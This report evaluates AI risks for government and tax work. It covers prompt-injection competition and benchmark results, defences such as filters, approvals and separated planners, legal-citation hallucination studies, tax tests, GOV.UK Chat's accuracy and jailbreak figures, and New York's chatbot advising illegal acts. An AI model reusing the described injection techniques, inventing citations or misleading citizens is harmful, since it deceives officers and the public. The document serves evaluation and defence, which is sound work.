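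The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on agents that used tools such as email succeeded more often (4.8 percent) than attacks on coding agents (2.5 percent).

Many attacks also worked on models other than their original target. The organisers reran 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the hardest target, and between 44 and 81 percent of them worked on each of the other models. But none of the selected attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with minor changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An office therefore can't assume that an attack written for another product will fail against the one it uses.

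Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Someone writing to a tax office would know less, although published forms and procedures make a government office's workings easier to guess than those of most companies. The organisers gave the full data to the British and American institutes, whose staff are among the paper's authors.

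### Results from September 2026

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 3 September, report results on nearly the same version of it. System cards are documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

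| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

This is a big improvement on 2025, when ten attempts from the first competition's benchmark were enough to break most models on nearly every target behaviour. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.0 percent of the time in the scenarios where agents used tools, which are the closest to office work. Most of its failures came when it operated a computer through the screen. Small differences between developers mean little, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection filters and OpenAI's model with safeguards on.

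The benchmark also keeps changing. The Decoder reported 2.0 percent for Opus 5 in July. By September the figure was 4.8 percent, after Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report and changed how the test handled blocked requests. An office comparing products should therefore use scores from the same edition.

Results were very different when Gray Swan used a stronger, automated attacker, which it trained on 40 coding scenarios and then gave 200 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 57 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because real attackers usually can't practise on their target.

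All of those successes came against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. The service can pass it requests that Fable 5.1's safety filters block, for example because they seem to involve hacking. About 64 percent of requests in the stress test were passed on this way, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Letters about vans should rarely trigger a filter for hacking, but an office that buys a model by name should still ask which other models may answer in its place.

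OpenAI also ran its own automated attacks, and Astra resisted 99.79 percent of those hidden in outside content, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had used the same general approach to train Astra, so Gray Swan's test is probably a better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

### How repeated attempts add up

Even a low success rate can be a serious risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 99 percent.

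| Attempts | If 1% succeed | If 0.1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Successful attacks cluster rather than occurring independently. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If successes were independent, they would have been spread over about 26 scenarios, but they occurred in only ten. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In one computer-use test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have given the attacker a 98 percent chance of at least one success, but even 200 attempts gave only a 78.6 percent chance.

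An office therefore can't tell from an average of 1 percent whether its system is slightly weak against every attack, or resists most attacks but is very vulnerable to a few. In the second case, a letter using one of those few attacks would probably work the first time, even if 500 copies of a letter using a different attack had all failed.

An attacker who finds wording that works will use it again, so later attempts may succeed more often than the first ones. A letter writer normally gets less feedback than a competition participant, but an agent that sends replies provides some. Offices can also learn from these attempts, and one that spots the tenth may block the next 490. If many offices use the same product, their risks are linked, because a letter that works on one may work on all of them.

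### Filters and warnings

Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks do worse against attackers who adapt to them. The study by Alizadeh and colleagues is still useful because it measured both how well defences protected the agent and how much they reduced its legitimate work. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. "Tasks done" is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

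| Defence | Tasks done (16 tasks) | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done (48 tasks) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Filter that detects injections | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Markers around outside text | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Choosing tools in advance | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |

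The figures are rough because the smaller test had only 64 pairs of tasks and attacks, so 7.8 percent is five successes and 3.1 percent is two. The results for repeating the user's request are also inconsistent. The 48 tasks include the original 16, so an agent that completed a quarter of the 16 could complete at most 75 percent of the 48, yet the reported figure is 79.1 percent. The agent must have behaved differently in the two tests. Debenedetti and colleagues had also found that several of these defences increased the number of tasks completed, perhaps because they emphasised the user's request.

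Filtering gave more consistent results. Before the agent acts on what a tool returns, such as the text of a letter, a small classifier checks it for instructions and stops the agent if it finds any. In both of Alizadeh's tests, this blocked nearly all the attacks but cut the work the agent completed almost in half. Debenedetti and colleagues also saw too many false alarms. Tax correspondence would be difficult for such a filter because an honest taxpayer may well write "please disregard my previous letter".

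Newer filters may be better, but their benefit varies. In the stress test on coding, Anthropic's filter cut the success rate of attempts against Fable 5.1 from 57 to 13 percent. For Claude Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the rate fell only from 40 to 38 percent. The results don't include a matching score for legitimate tasks, so they don't show how much legitimate work the filter would interrupt.

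Putting markers around outside text did little in either test, and it cost about eight percentage points of completed work.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model itself. They rank the sources of text, usually with the operator's instructions first, the user's second and documents last. They then create many examples in which a lower source contradicts a higher one, and reward the model for following the higher one. OpenAI also uses an automated attacker to produce malicious instructions for training. Astra scored 99.99 percent on OpenAI's test in which users try to override the operator.

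This training can be less robust than its first results suggest. Alizadeh and colleagues cite SecAlign, a training method with near-zero attack success and no reported loss of performance. Meta's SecAlign-70B was later among the open models tested in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and these were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models.

A model trained to resist injection may also ignore requests it should act on. Documents contain many legitimate requests, and one of the simulated bank's tasks is to update a customer's address from a file. If the caterer writes that she has moved, the agent should propose a change to her record, but if her letter asks for another taxpayer's address, the agent should not look it up. A model that treated every request in a letter as an attack would be useless for correspondence. OpenAI says that its training preserves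 legitimate work, but the injection scores don't measure whether it does.

### Asking a person to approve actions

An agent can also wait for the user's approval before a consequential step, such as sending a message. OpenAI tested a written policy that told its models when to wait. The tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions in simulated workplaces, so they measured mistakes more than responses to planted instructions.

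The policy helped the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much more than it helped Astra. Harmful outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 percent of cases for Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra. Data leaks fell from 14.1 to 8.8 percent for Sol, while Astra's rate was 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it.

A model that has obeyed an attacker may not ask for approval, so it is safer for ordinary software to hold every outgoing message until an officer releases it. But if an agent handles 200 files a day and needs three approvals for each, at 20 seconds per approval, the officer spends more than three hours a day reviewing them, and will probably stop reading the requests carefully long before the end.

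Anthropic has automated part of this step. Its "auto mode" combines the injection filter with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In the browser test, it reduced successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 2.6 percent to zero. Auto mode saves the officer time, but the judgement again depends on a model that can make mistakes.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The last approach is to decide what the agent may do before it reads anything from outside. In the simplest version, the model first selects the tools that the user's request requires. An agent that only has to summarise letters gets a tool for reading them but none for sending email. Debenedetti and colleagues found that this reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5 percent. However, in 17 percent of their test cases, the tools needed for the task were also sufficient for the attack. For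 example, an agent that has to answer the caterer must be able to send a reply.

CaMeL (2025), designed by a team that included some of AgentDojo's developers, goes further. If an officer asks the agent to compare the caterer's mileage log with last year's return and save a draft reply, one model sees only this request and writes a short program with those steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and extracts the mileage figures. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that data against the office's rules before each action. A hidden instruction in the letter to email the return to a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the second model can't add one.

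PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a related Microsoft design called FIDES, which also controls how information flows through an agent. The protection in such designs doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. However, Alizadeh and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had systematically tested CaMeL against the kind of attack they studied, which targets data the agent has already seen.

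These designs are less useful for tasks that nobody can plan in advance. An officer can't tell such an agent to "do whatever the letter requires", because the letter's contents would then determine the steps. If the mileage log refers to a second garage, the agent may have to stop and ask the officer for a new request. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules about which data can go where. These drawbacks may be acceptable for cases that follow the same steps every time, and tax offices have many such cases.

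A separate planner also does little against an attacker who only wants to change the content of an answer, as the lawyers behind the Brazilian filings did. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing containing an instruction to always recommend that hotel. The agent takes no forbidden step, so the rules don't block it. Experiments also tend to miss this kind of attack, because it is much easier for a program to check whether an email left the system than whether a summary is fair.

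## Experiments on legal citations and tax questions

Legal citations are easier to score than summaries because anyone can look up whether a ruling exists. But a citation to a real ruling can also be misleading, so researchers have to look for three kinds of error.

Suppose the draft decision in the caterer's case cites a ruling to support the claim that a trader can deduct nothing for a van that has any private use. The model may have invented the ruling, or the ruling may be real but hold something else, such as that the trader can deduct the business share of the cost. Or it may support the claim, but a higher court has since overruled it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation must also suit the jurisdiction, the date and the court. A ruling from another state may not bind the tax office, even if the draft describes it accurately.

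### How researchers score legal answers

The easiest method is to ask questions with known answers, such as which court decided a case, and have a program compare the replies with a database. This allows very large tests, but only of facts that are already recorded. Researchers can also look up every citation a model produces. A lawyer or another model has to read the source to judge whether it supports a claim. This is slow, and readers can disagree. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that attorneys marking the same answers agreed on only about 83 percent of the individual points.

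In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) combined these checks in a test of 72 research tasks on Chinese law. They score each citation on whether the source exists, whether the report describes the source faithfully, and whether the source supports the claim. They then multiply the three scores, so a zero on any one makes the citation's overall score zero.

Their results also show that a citation score can make a product look better than it is. Farui, a Chinese legal service, came first for trustworthy citations with 0.91 out of 1, but scored only 0.03 for the amount of legal evidence in its reports. A report without any citations would have received a perfect 1 for trustworthy citations.

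### The first large tests

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four general models without search tools more than 800,000 questions about American federal cases. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of court and set 14 tasks, from naming the judge who wrote an opinion to stating its central holding.

For nine of the tasks, the researchers compared the replies with known answers. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58 percent of these questions and Llama 2 on 88 percent. The researchers had no answer key for the other five tasks, so they asked each question twice and counted contradictory replies as a hallucination. This method misses any error that a model repeats, yet replies about a case's central holding contradicted each other at least 63 percent of the time.

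These figures don't mean that 58 percent of the citations in a GPT-4 draft would have been false, because many questions concerned details that a draft wouldn't mention and the sample included obscure cases from every period. The pattern of errors is more useful than the average. Models did worst on the lowest courts and best on famous Supreme Court cases, as expected if they guess about rare facts. They also tended to accept false premises, for example by giving the year a case was overruled when it never had been.

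The obvious remedy was to connect a model to a legal database, and by 2024 the main American publishers were selling products that did this. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these products on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts.

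The researchers marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims, so a product could link only to real cases and still hallucinate. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 percent. GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43 percent, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The third product, Ask Practical Law AI, had about the same rate as Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions, and more than two in five of its complete answers were wrong.

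Many of the remaining errors involved real cases. Westlaw's product stated that the Supreme Court had adopted a rule about loan collateral in *Robers v. United States*, although the court had decided the opposite. It also stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI presented an abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

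Magesh and colleagues ran these tests between March and May 2024, and the rates they found are now more dated than the definitions. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reasonably warns against applying those rates to the products on sale now.

### Invented cases in newer models

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave eight successive default ChatGPT models 92 drafting requests based on documents that had got people into trouble in court, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases.

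The rate of false citations fell from around 25 percent for GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one false citation at that GPT-4o version's rate, and a 49 percent chance at GPT-5.1's.

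Models still need search to find legal citations. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on recovering citations from memory, and the best scored below 7 out of 100. Nearly all the models usually gave a specific but wrong authority instead of declining to answer.

Drozdov and colleagues, at the testing company Vals AI, measured how much search helps models answer questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the benchmark's 413 questions, and other attorneys reviewed them. The researchers tested thirteen models released in the first half of 2026 as agents that could search the web and a database of court opinions and read the results. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, answered 42.9 percent of the questions fully correctly with these tools and 8.7 percent without them.

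Questions have about nine criteria on average, such as naming the controlling statute or an exception to it. An answer fails if it misses any criterion or includes an invalid source link. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 earned 85 percent of the available marks. If it had met each of nine criteria with that probability, independently of the others, it would have passed about 24 percent of the questions. Its actual pass rate was much higher, so the criteria it missed must have been concentrated in certain questions.

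Across all the models, about 31 percent of answers met every criterion, but roughly one in seven of those, or 4.3 percent of all answers, failed on their sources. Besides invented cases, the problems included dead links, links to the wrong document and, in one example, no citations at all.

Models have improved quickly since then. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's live results table, *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.8 percent, while Opus 4.8 scored 43.8 percent. But newer models are not always better at legal research, since GPT-6 Astra scored slightly below GPT-5.5.

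A lawyer would also miss some of the nine criteria, so a failure rate of 44 percent doesn't show that the best agent is worse than a lawyer. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 American research questions, and accuracy made up half of the score. The products finished within four points of each other, and LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that they beat the lawyers on accuracy. A tax office might reasonably prefer an agent's research to an overworked officer's, but it would still need to know which of the agent's answers to distrust.

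### Real cases that a model misuses

Better search gives a model more real cases to cite, but also more chances to misuse them. Li and colleagues saw this when they added search tools to one Chinese model. A tool for searching legislation made its citations slightly more trustworthy. When they added a tool for searching cases, the 72 reports contained 146 case citations, compared with four in the version without tools. The reports contained much more legal evidence, but the trust score fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

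Drozdov and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble with conflicting authorities. The models passed 20 percent of the questions that required them to reconcile several sources, compared with 30 percent of the rest, and every model did worse on the questions that required reconciliation. For the caterer, an agent might have to combine a statute on business expenses, a special rule for vehicles and two rulings that disagree about commuting. It could quote real sources accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

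The evidence on outdated law is more mixed. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled earlier ones and asked them to name the overruled cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro named all of them for 73 percent of the 236 opinions, and GPT-5 did so for 71 percent. GPT-5's rate was 82 percent for opinions since 1954 but only 35 percent for those before 1882. Some errors were partial, such as naming only one of two overruled cases.

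This test was in one way easier than an officer's task, because the model already had the opinion that changed the law. The agents in *Legal Research Bench* had to find such opinions themselves. They passed 28.7 percent of the questions about whether a rule was still good law, slightly above their overall average of 27.2 percent.

### What automatic checkers catch

Invented cases are now largely preventable. A program can extract every citation from a draft, look it up, and block the draft if the name and number don't match a real case. This check would probably have caught the three missing judgments in the KMG Wires assessment before the officer signed it. The other two errors require different checks.

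| Check | Invented case | Real case misdescribed | Case no longer good law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the name and number | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare the claim with the cited passage | Finds it | Often finds it, with false alarms | Misses it |
| Consult a citator | Finds it | Misses it | Usually finds it |

Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked agents to find them. GPT-5 found 84 percent of the planted errors, but only 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (63 percent), but 76 percent of its flags were correct. All but the weakest model found more than 80 percent of the invented cases and mismatched names. Wrong page numbers were much harder to find, and GPT-5 found only about half of them.

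Part of the difficulty was that the free database the agents searched lacks some opinions and many page numbers. When a correct citation was missing from the database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged it as a hallucination 66 percent of the time. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere, and made this mistake 25 percent of the time. The database also doesn't record whether a case is still good law, so an office that relied on it alone would have no protection against the third error.

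Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, isolated misdescription by altering genuine citations to point to either an unrelated case or a different page of the right case. Fourteen model set-ups then read the passage at the altered citation and judged whether it supported the claim. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in lawyers' briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was about the right subject, even if it didn't support the claim.

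Wrong page numbers are only a stand-in for the mistakes that models make when drafting, and an adjacent page may sometimes support the claim. But the figures give an idea of the workload. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught about 60 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the correct citations. If an office's drafts contained 1,000 citations, 50 of which misdescribed a real case, a checker with these rates would find 30 and miss 20. It would also raise about 124 false alarms, so an officer would have to read about 154 judgments to confirm 30 errors. When instructed to verify the exact page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

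A citator can also miss outdated law. In the *Casey* example, Lexis+ AI cited a later case that had described the *Casey* standard, rather than *Casey* itself. No court had overturned that later case, so a citator check on it would have found nothing wrong, even though the standard it described was outdated.

Checking is still useful despite these limits. Li and colleagues found that reports improved more when the model revised them using feedback on whether sources existed, were described faithfully and supported the claims than when a filter only removed sources that didn't exist. A tax office that buys a "citation checker" should therefore ask which of these three things it checks.

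### Tests on tax

The answer to a tax question can include a wrong amount even if every citation is right. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gives a model all the information for a 2024 US personal tax return and asks it to calculate the return. The cases come from tests that the company Column Tax uses for its own software. A return counts as correct only if the amount on every evaluated line matches exactly, because the IRS expects exact returns. A separate, more lenient score allows a difference of $5 on each line. Each model attempts the returns four times to show how consistently it is right.

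For example, a single employee under 65 who earned $50,000 in 2024 and has no other income or credits subtracts the standard deduction of $14,600, leaving taxable income of $35,400. The rate is 10 percent on the first $11,600 and 12 percent on the rest. But people with taxable income below $100,000 have to use the IRS's tax table, which taxes everyone within a $50 band on the middle amount, here $35,425. The tax is $1,160 + 12% × ($35,425 − $11,600) = $4,019.

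| | Correct return | Rates applied without the tax table | Deduction from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deduction | $14,600 | $14,600 | $13,850 |
| Taxable income | $35,400 | $35,400 | $36,150 |
| Tax | $4,019 | $4,016 | $4,109 |
| Strict score | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Lenient score | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

A model that applies the rates directly gets an answer that is $3 off, which fails only the strict score. A model that uses the previous year's deduction overstates the tax by $90, though its arithmetic is correct. An even smaller mistake can cause a larger loss when a rule has an all-or-nothing threshold. For example, if a $1,000 relief is available to people earning no more than $30,000, and the model applies it only to those earning less than $30,000, someone who earns exactly $30,000 loses the full $1,000.

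Ordinary tax software avoids such errors once somebody has entered the right rules, so it is safer to have a model extract the figures from a taxpayer's papers and let the software calculate the tax. The model would still have to decide how to classify those figures, such as how much of the caterer's garage bill is a business cost.

That decision means applying a statute to facts. *Legal Research Bench* tests this skill, although tax is not among its eight areas of law. In one sample question, a Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers that break down, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The model has to work out whether the company can stop paying the finance firm that owns the trailers. Under a state statute, the company must keep paying once it has accepted the goods, whatever their condition, but the statute applies only if the lease meets several requirements. The 13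 models passed about a quarter of the questions that involved interpreting statutes. They passed an average of 32 percent of the questions on administrative and regulatory law, the area closest to a tax office's work.

Answers to taxpayers' questions need to be marked just as strictly. If the caterer asks whether she can deduct her van, and the answer correctly explains the business share but omits the need for a mileage log, she could lose the deduction. *TaxPraBen* (2026) tested 19 general models on Chinese tax practice. Chinese models did better on local terminology and policy, but every model was weak at calculation and tax reasoning. Most tax questions require both local knowledge and reasoning, because the answer has to state the local rule and apply it to the taxpayer's figures.

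### What the tests leave out

The questions in these tests set out the relevant facts. The trailer example explains in two paragraphs who chose the goods, who bought them and what the lease terms are. The caterer's file has forty pages, some of them in Portuguese, and nobody has marked the invoice that contradicts the mileage log. A model that can answer the legal question correctly could still get her case wrong by missing that invoice.

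Another difference is that agents in *Legal Research Bench* have up to three hours per question. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon took about 52 minutes and $8.74 on average, which few tax offices could spend on every letter. Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored almost the same in about five minutes for $0.59. But somebody then has to check the answer, and the benchmark does not measure how well a hurried officer would do that.

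The tests also favour settled, well-documented law. Drozdov and colleagues include only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, and they fix the date of the answer where the law may change. But a tax officer may have to apply a rule that changed last week, or a municipal charge that hardly anyone has written about. Verma's checker and that of Liu and colleagues cover only citations to court cases, whereas a tax decision may rest mainly on statutes, regulations and circulars. Neither test would cover an invented paragraph of a real circular.

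Nearly all of this research concerns the United States or China. American researchers can look up most federal opinions, and Canada has a free public database that covers all its courts. In a country that publishes few tax rulings, retrieval systems will find little, and a checker can't distinguish an invented ruling from a real one that isn't online. If it flags both, officers will learn to ignore it, but if it accepts both, it will miss invented rulings, the one error that automatic checks otherwise catch well.

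## Tests and pilots of chatbots that answer citizens

No official reads a public chatbot's answer before a citizen acts on it, whereas an officer can look up a ruling before signing a decision. Citizens also have trouble noticing errors, because people seldom ask about rules they already know. Several governments have published accuracy figures for their chatbots, and auditors and journalists have run their own tests. Britain's GOV.UK Chat has one of the fullest public records.

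### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

The Government Digital Service (GDS), the British government's central digital team, built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the design, a retrieval system that draws only on guidance published on GOV.UK, the government's website.

Suppose the caterer lives in Britain and asks whether she can claim the cost of a van she also drives at weekends. Before she types anything, software has filtered the site's pages to favour current, authoritative ones and exclude any that contain personal data. It has also split the pages into sections but kept their headings, so a paragraph about vehicle costs stays attached to a heading that limits it to, say, the self-employed.

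When she sends her question, one guardrail checks whether it is inappropriate, and a language model classifies the type of request. For example, "Can I claim for my van?" is a question about guidance, while "Should I buy a van or lease one?" is a request for advice, which the service does not give. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask her to clarify.

A search program finds sections close in meaning to her question, then reorders them by document type so that a current guide should rank above an old news item. The language model, one of Anthropic's Claude models in the latest version, receives these sections with instructions to answer only from them and to cite them. If they cover only part of the question, it gives a partial answer and points her to the nearest guidance. A second guardrail checks the answer before she sees it. The process takes 10.7 seconds on average. GDS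 is considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, but it would have to redesign some of the guardrails first.

This design avoids several of the dangers in the tax office. The chatbot has no taxpayer records to leak, its links lead to real pages, and an attacker who wanted to hide instructions in its sources would have to get them published on GOV.UK. But the search can still return the wrong section, and the model can leave out an important condition. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance for users, warns that the tool can hallucinate and asks people to check answers against the linked pages. It also recommends clearing earlier messages before changing the subject, because the model uses them as context and answers more accurately without them.

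### What the 90 percent measures

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has run two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK app. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent because of the team's changes and better models.

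Subject experts and automated tools, including language models, marked the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Answers that failed this strict test often addressed only part of the question. If a parent asked how to apply for free childcare and whether being on leave affected it, a reply that explained only how to apply would fail.

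The remaining 10 percent were therefore not all false. But leaving out a deadline, for instance, can do as much harm as a false statement. GDS treats factual accuracy and completeness as separate criteria when it develops the system, so users would learn much more if it published the two scores separately instead of as a combined figure.

The chatbot also answers only 88 percent of in-scope questions. If the accuracy figure covers only answered questions, 1,000 in-scope questions would produce 792 accurate answers, 88 that fell short and 120 with no answer. A more cautious chatbot that answered 60 percent of questions with 95 percent accuracy would score higher on accuracy but give only 570 accurate answers. Some people in the web pilot got no answer because of how they phrased their question, so GDS added the clarifying questions.

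For the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within scope. A random sample of that size gives a margin of error of less than two percentage points on a score of 90 percent, so sampling error is a smaller concern than the marking. A model acting as judge may overlook the same omissions as the model that wrote the answer. The score would be easier to interpret alongside figures on how often the automated judges and the experts agreed.

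GDS also says that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. The benchmark CitizenQuery-UK tests those assistants on such questions. GDS's claim is plausible, but the higher score is partly a result of the marking, because answers are marked against the content of GOV.UK, which is the only source GOV.UK Chat can use.

User surveys are a weaker guide. In a follow-up survey, 73 percent of app users found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses GDS lists for the app pilot. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could be from about 59 to 84 percent. Users would probably also have been satisfied with a fluent answer that left out a condition.

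GDS released the chatbot in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. It also reports that the chatbot was performing as well as in the recent pilot. If all of those questions were within scope, about 1,300 answers fell short in seven weeks.

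### The 508 failed jailbreaks

During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, about one for every 52 questions. Its guardrails blocked all of them.

A run of failures does not mean that the success rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all 508 fail is then (1 − p)⁵⁰⁸. This equals 5 percent when

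p = 1 − 0.05^(1/508) ≈ 0.0059

If the true success rate were above about 0.6 percent, the chance of at least one attempt succeeding would have been 95 percent or more. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is therefore about 0.6 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same result.

Successes in the agent experiments were not independent, and these attempts may not have been either. If 50 people had made the 508 attempts, each trying minor variations on one trick, the evidence would be closer to that from 50 independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 5.8 percent.

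The bound also applies only to attackers like those in the pilots, who were members of the public trying out a new service. Unlike the participants in Gray Swan's competitions, they had no prize to win. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reported before the web pilot that internal testers, who were more determined, had produced jailbreaks, and that no language model is immune. GDS strengthened the guardrails afterwards. In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords for the government that Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic had helped with the guardrails and with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Those tests are a better guide than the 508 attempts to what a skilled attacker could do.

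If GDS counts attempts mainly through its guardrails' alerts, the figures would also leave out attacks that raised no alert, just as courts miss hidden instructions that nobody notices.

For now, a successful jailbreak would mostly embarrass the government. The attacker would see offensive or absurd text and could post a screenshot, but other users would be unaffected. GDS is now experimenting with agents that could complete tasks for people. An upper bound of 0.6 percent is reassuring for a chatbot that reads public web pages, but would be far too high for an agent that could change somebody's benefit claim.

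### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service and promising trusted information from more than 2,000 city web pages. It often gave advice that would have led its users to break the law. The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that when journalists asked whether landlords had to accept tenants who paid with housing vouchers, the chatbot said no. New York landlords do have to accept them, with a minor exception for small buildings where the landlord lives. Rosalind Black, the housing director at the charity Legal Services NYC, then tested the chatbot. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that there was no limit on residential rents.

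New York City's chatbot also told businesses that they could take a share of workers' tips and refuse cash. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept the service online while staff worked on the problems, and that the city added a warning not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The warning was on the web page but apparently not in the model's context.

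The journalists also found that the chatbot could answer the same question differently for different users. A tenants' lawyer had asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord did not make repairs, and had received a firm no. The Markup sent the identical question twice and got two responses that differed sharply from his. The city may have been changing the system at the time.

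More than a year later, the city's own auditors still found this inconsistency. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how auditors asked about business waste and were told that the chatbot only covered city government topics. When they asked again, they got a detailed answer. The chatbot gave a useful answer about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors point out that this could put people with learning disabilities, or with English as a second language, at a disadvantage. Of 48 questions that city staff thought the chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23, including who the mayor was.

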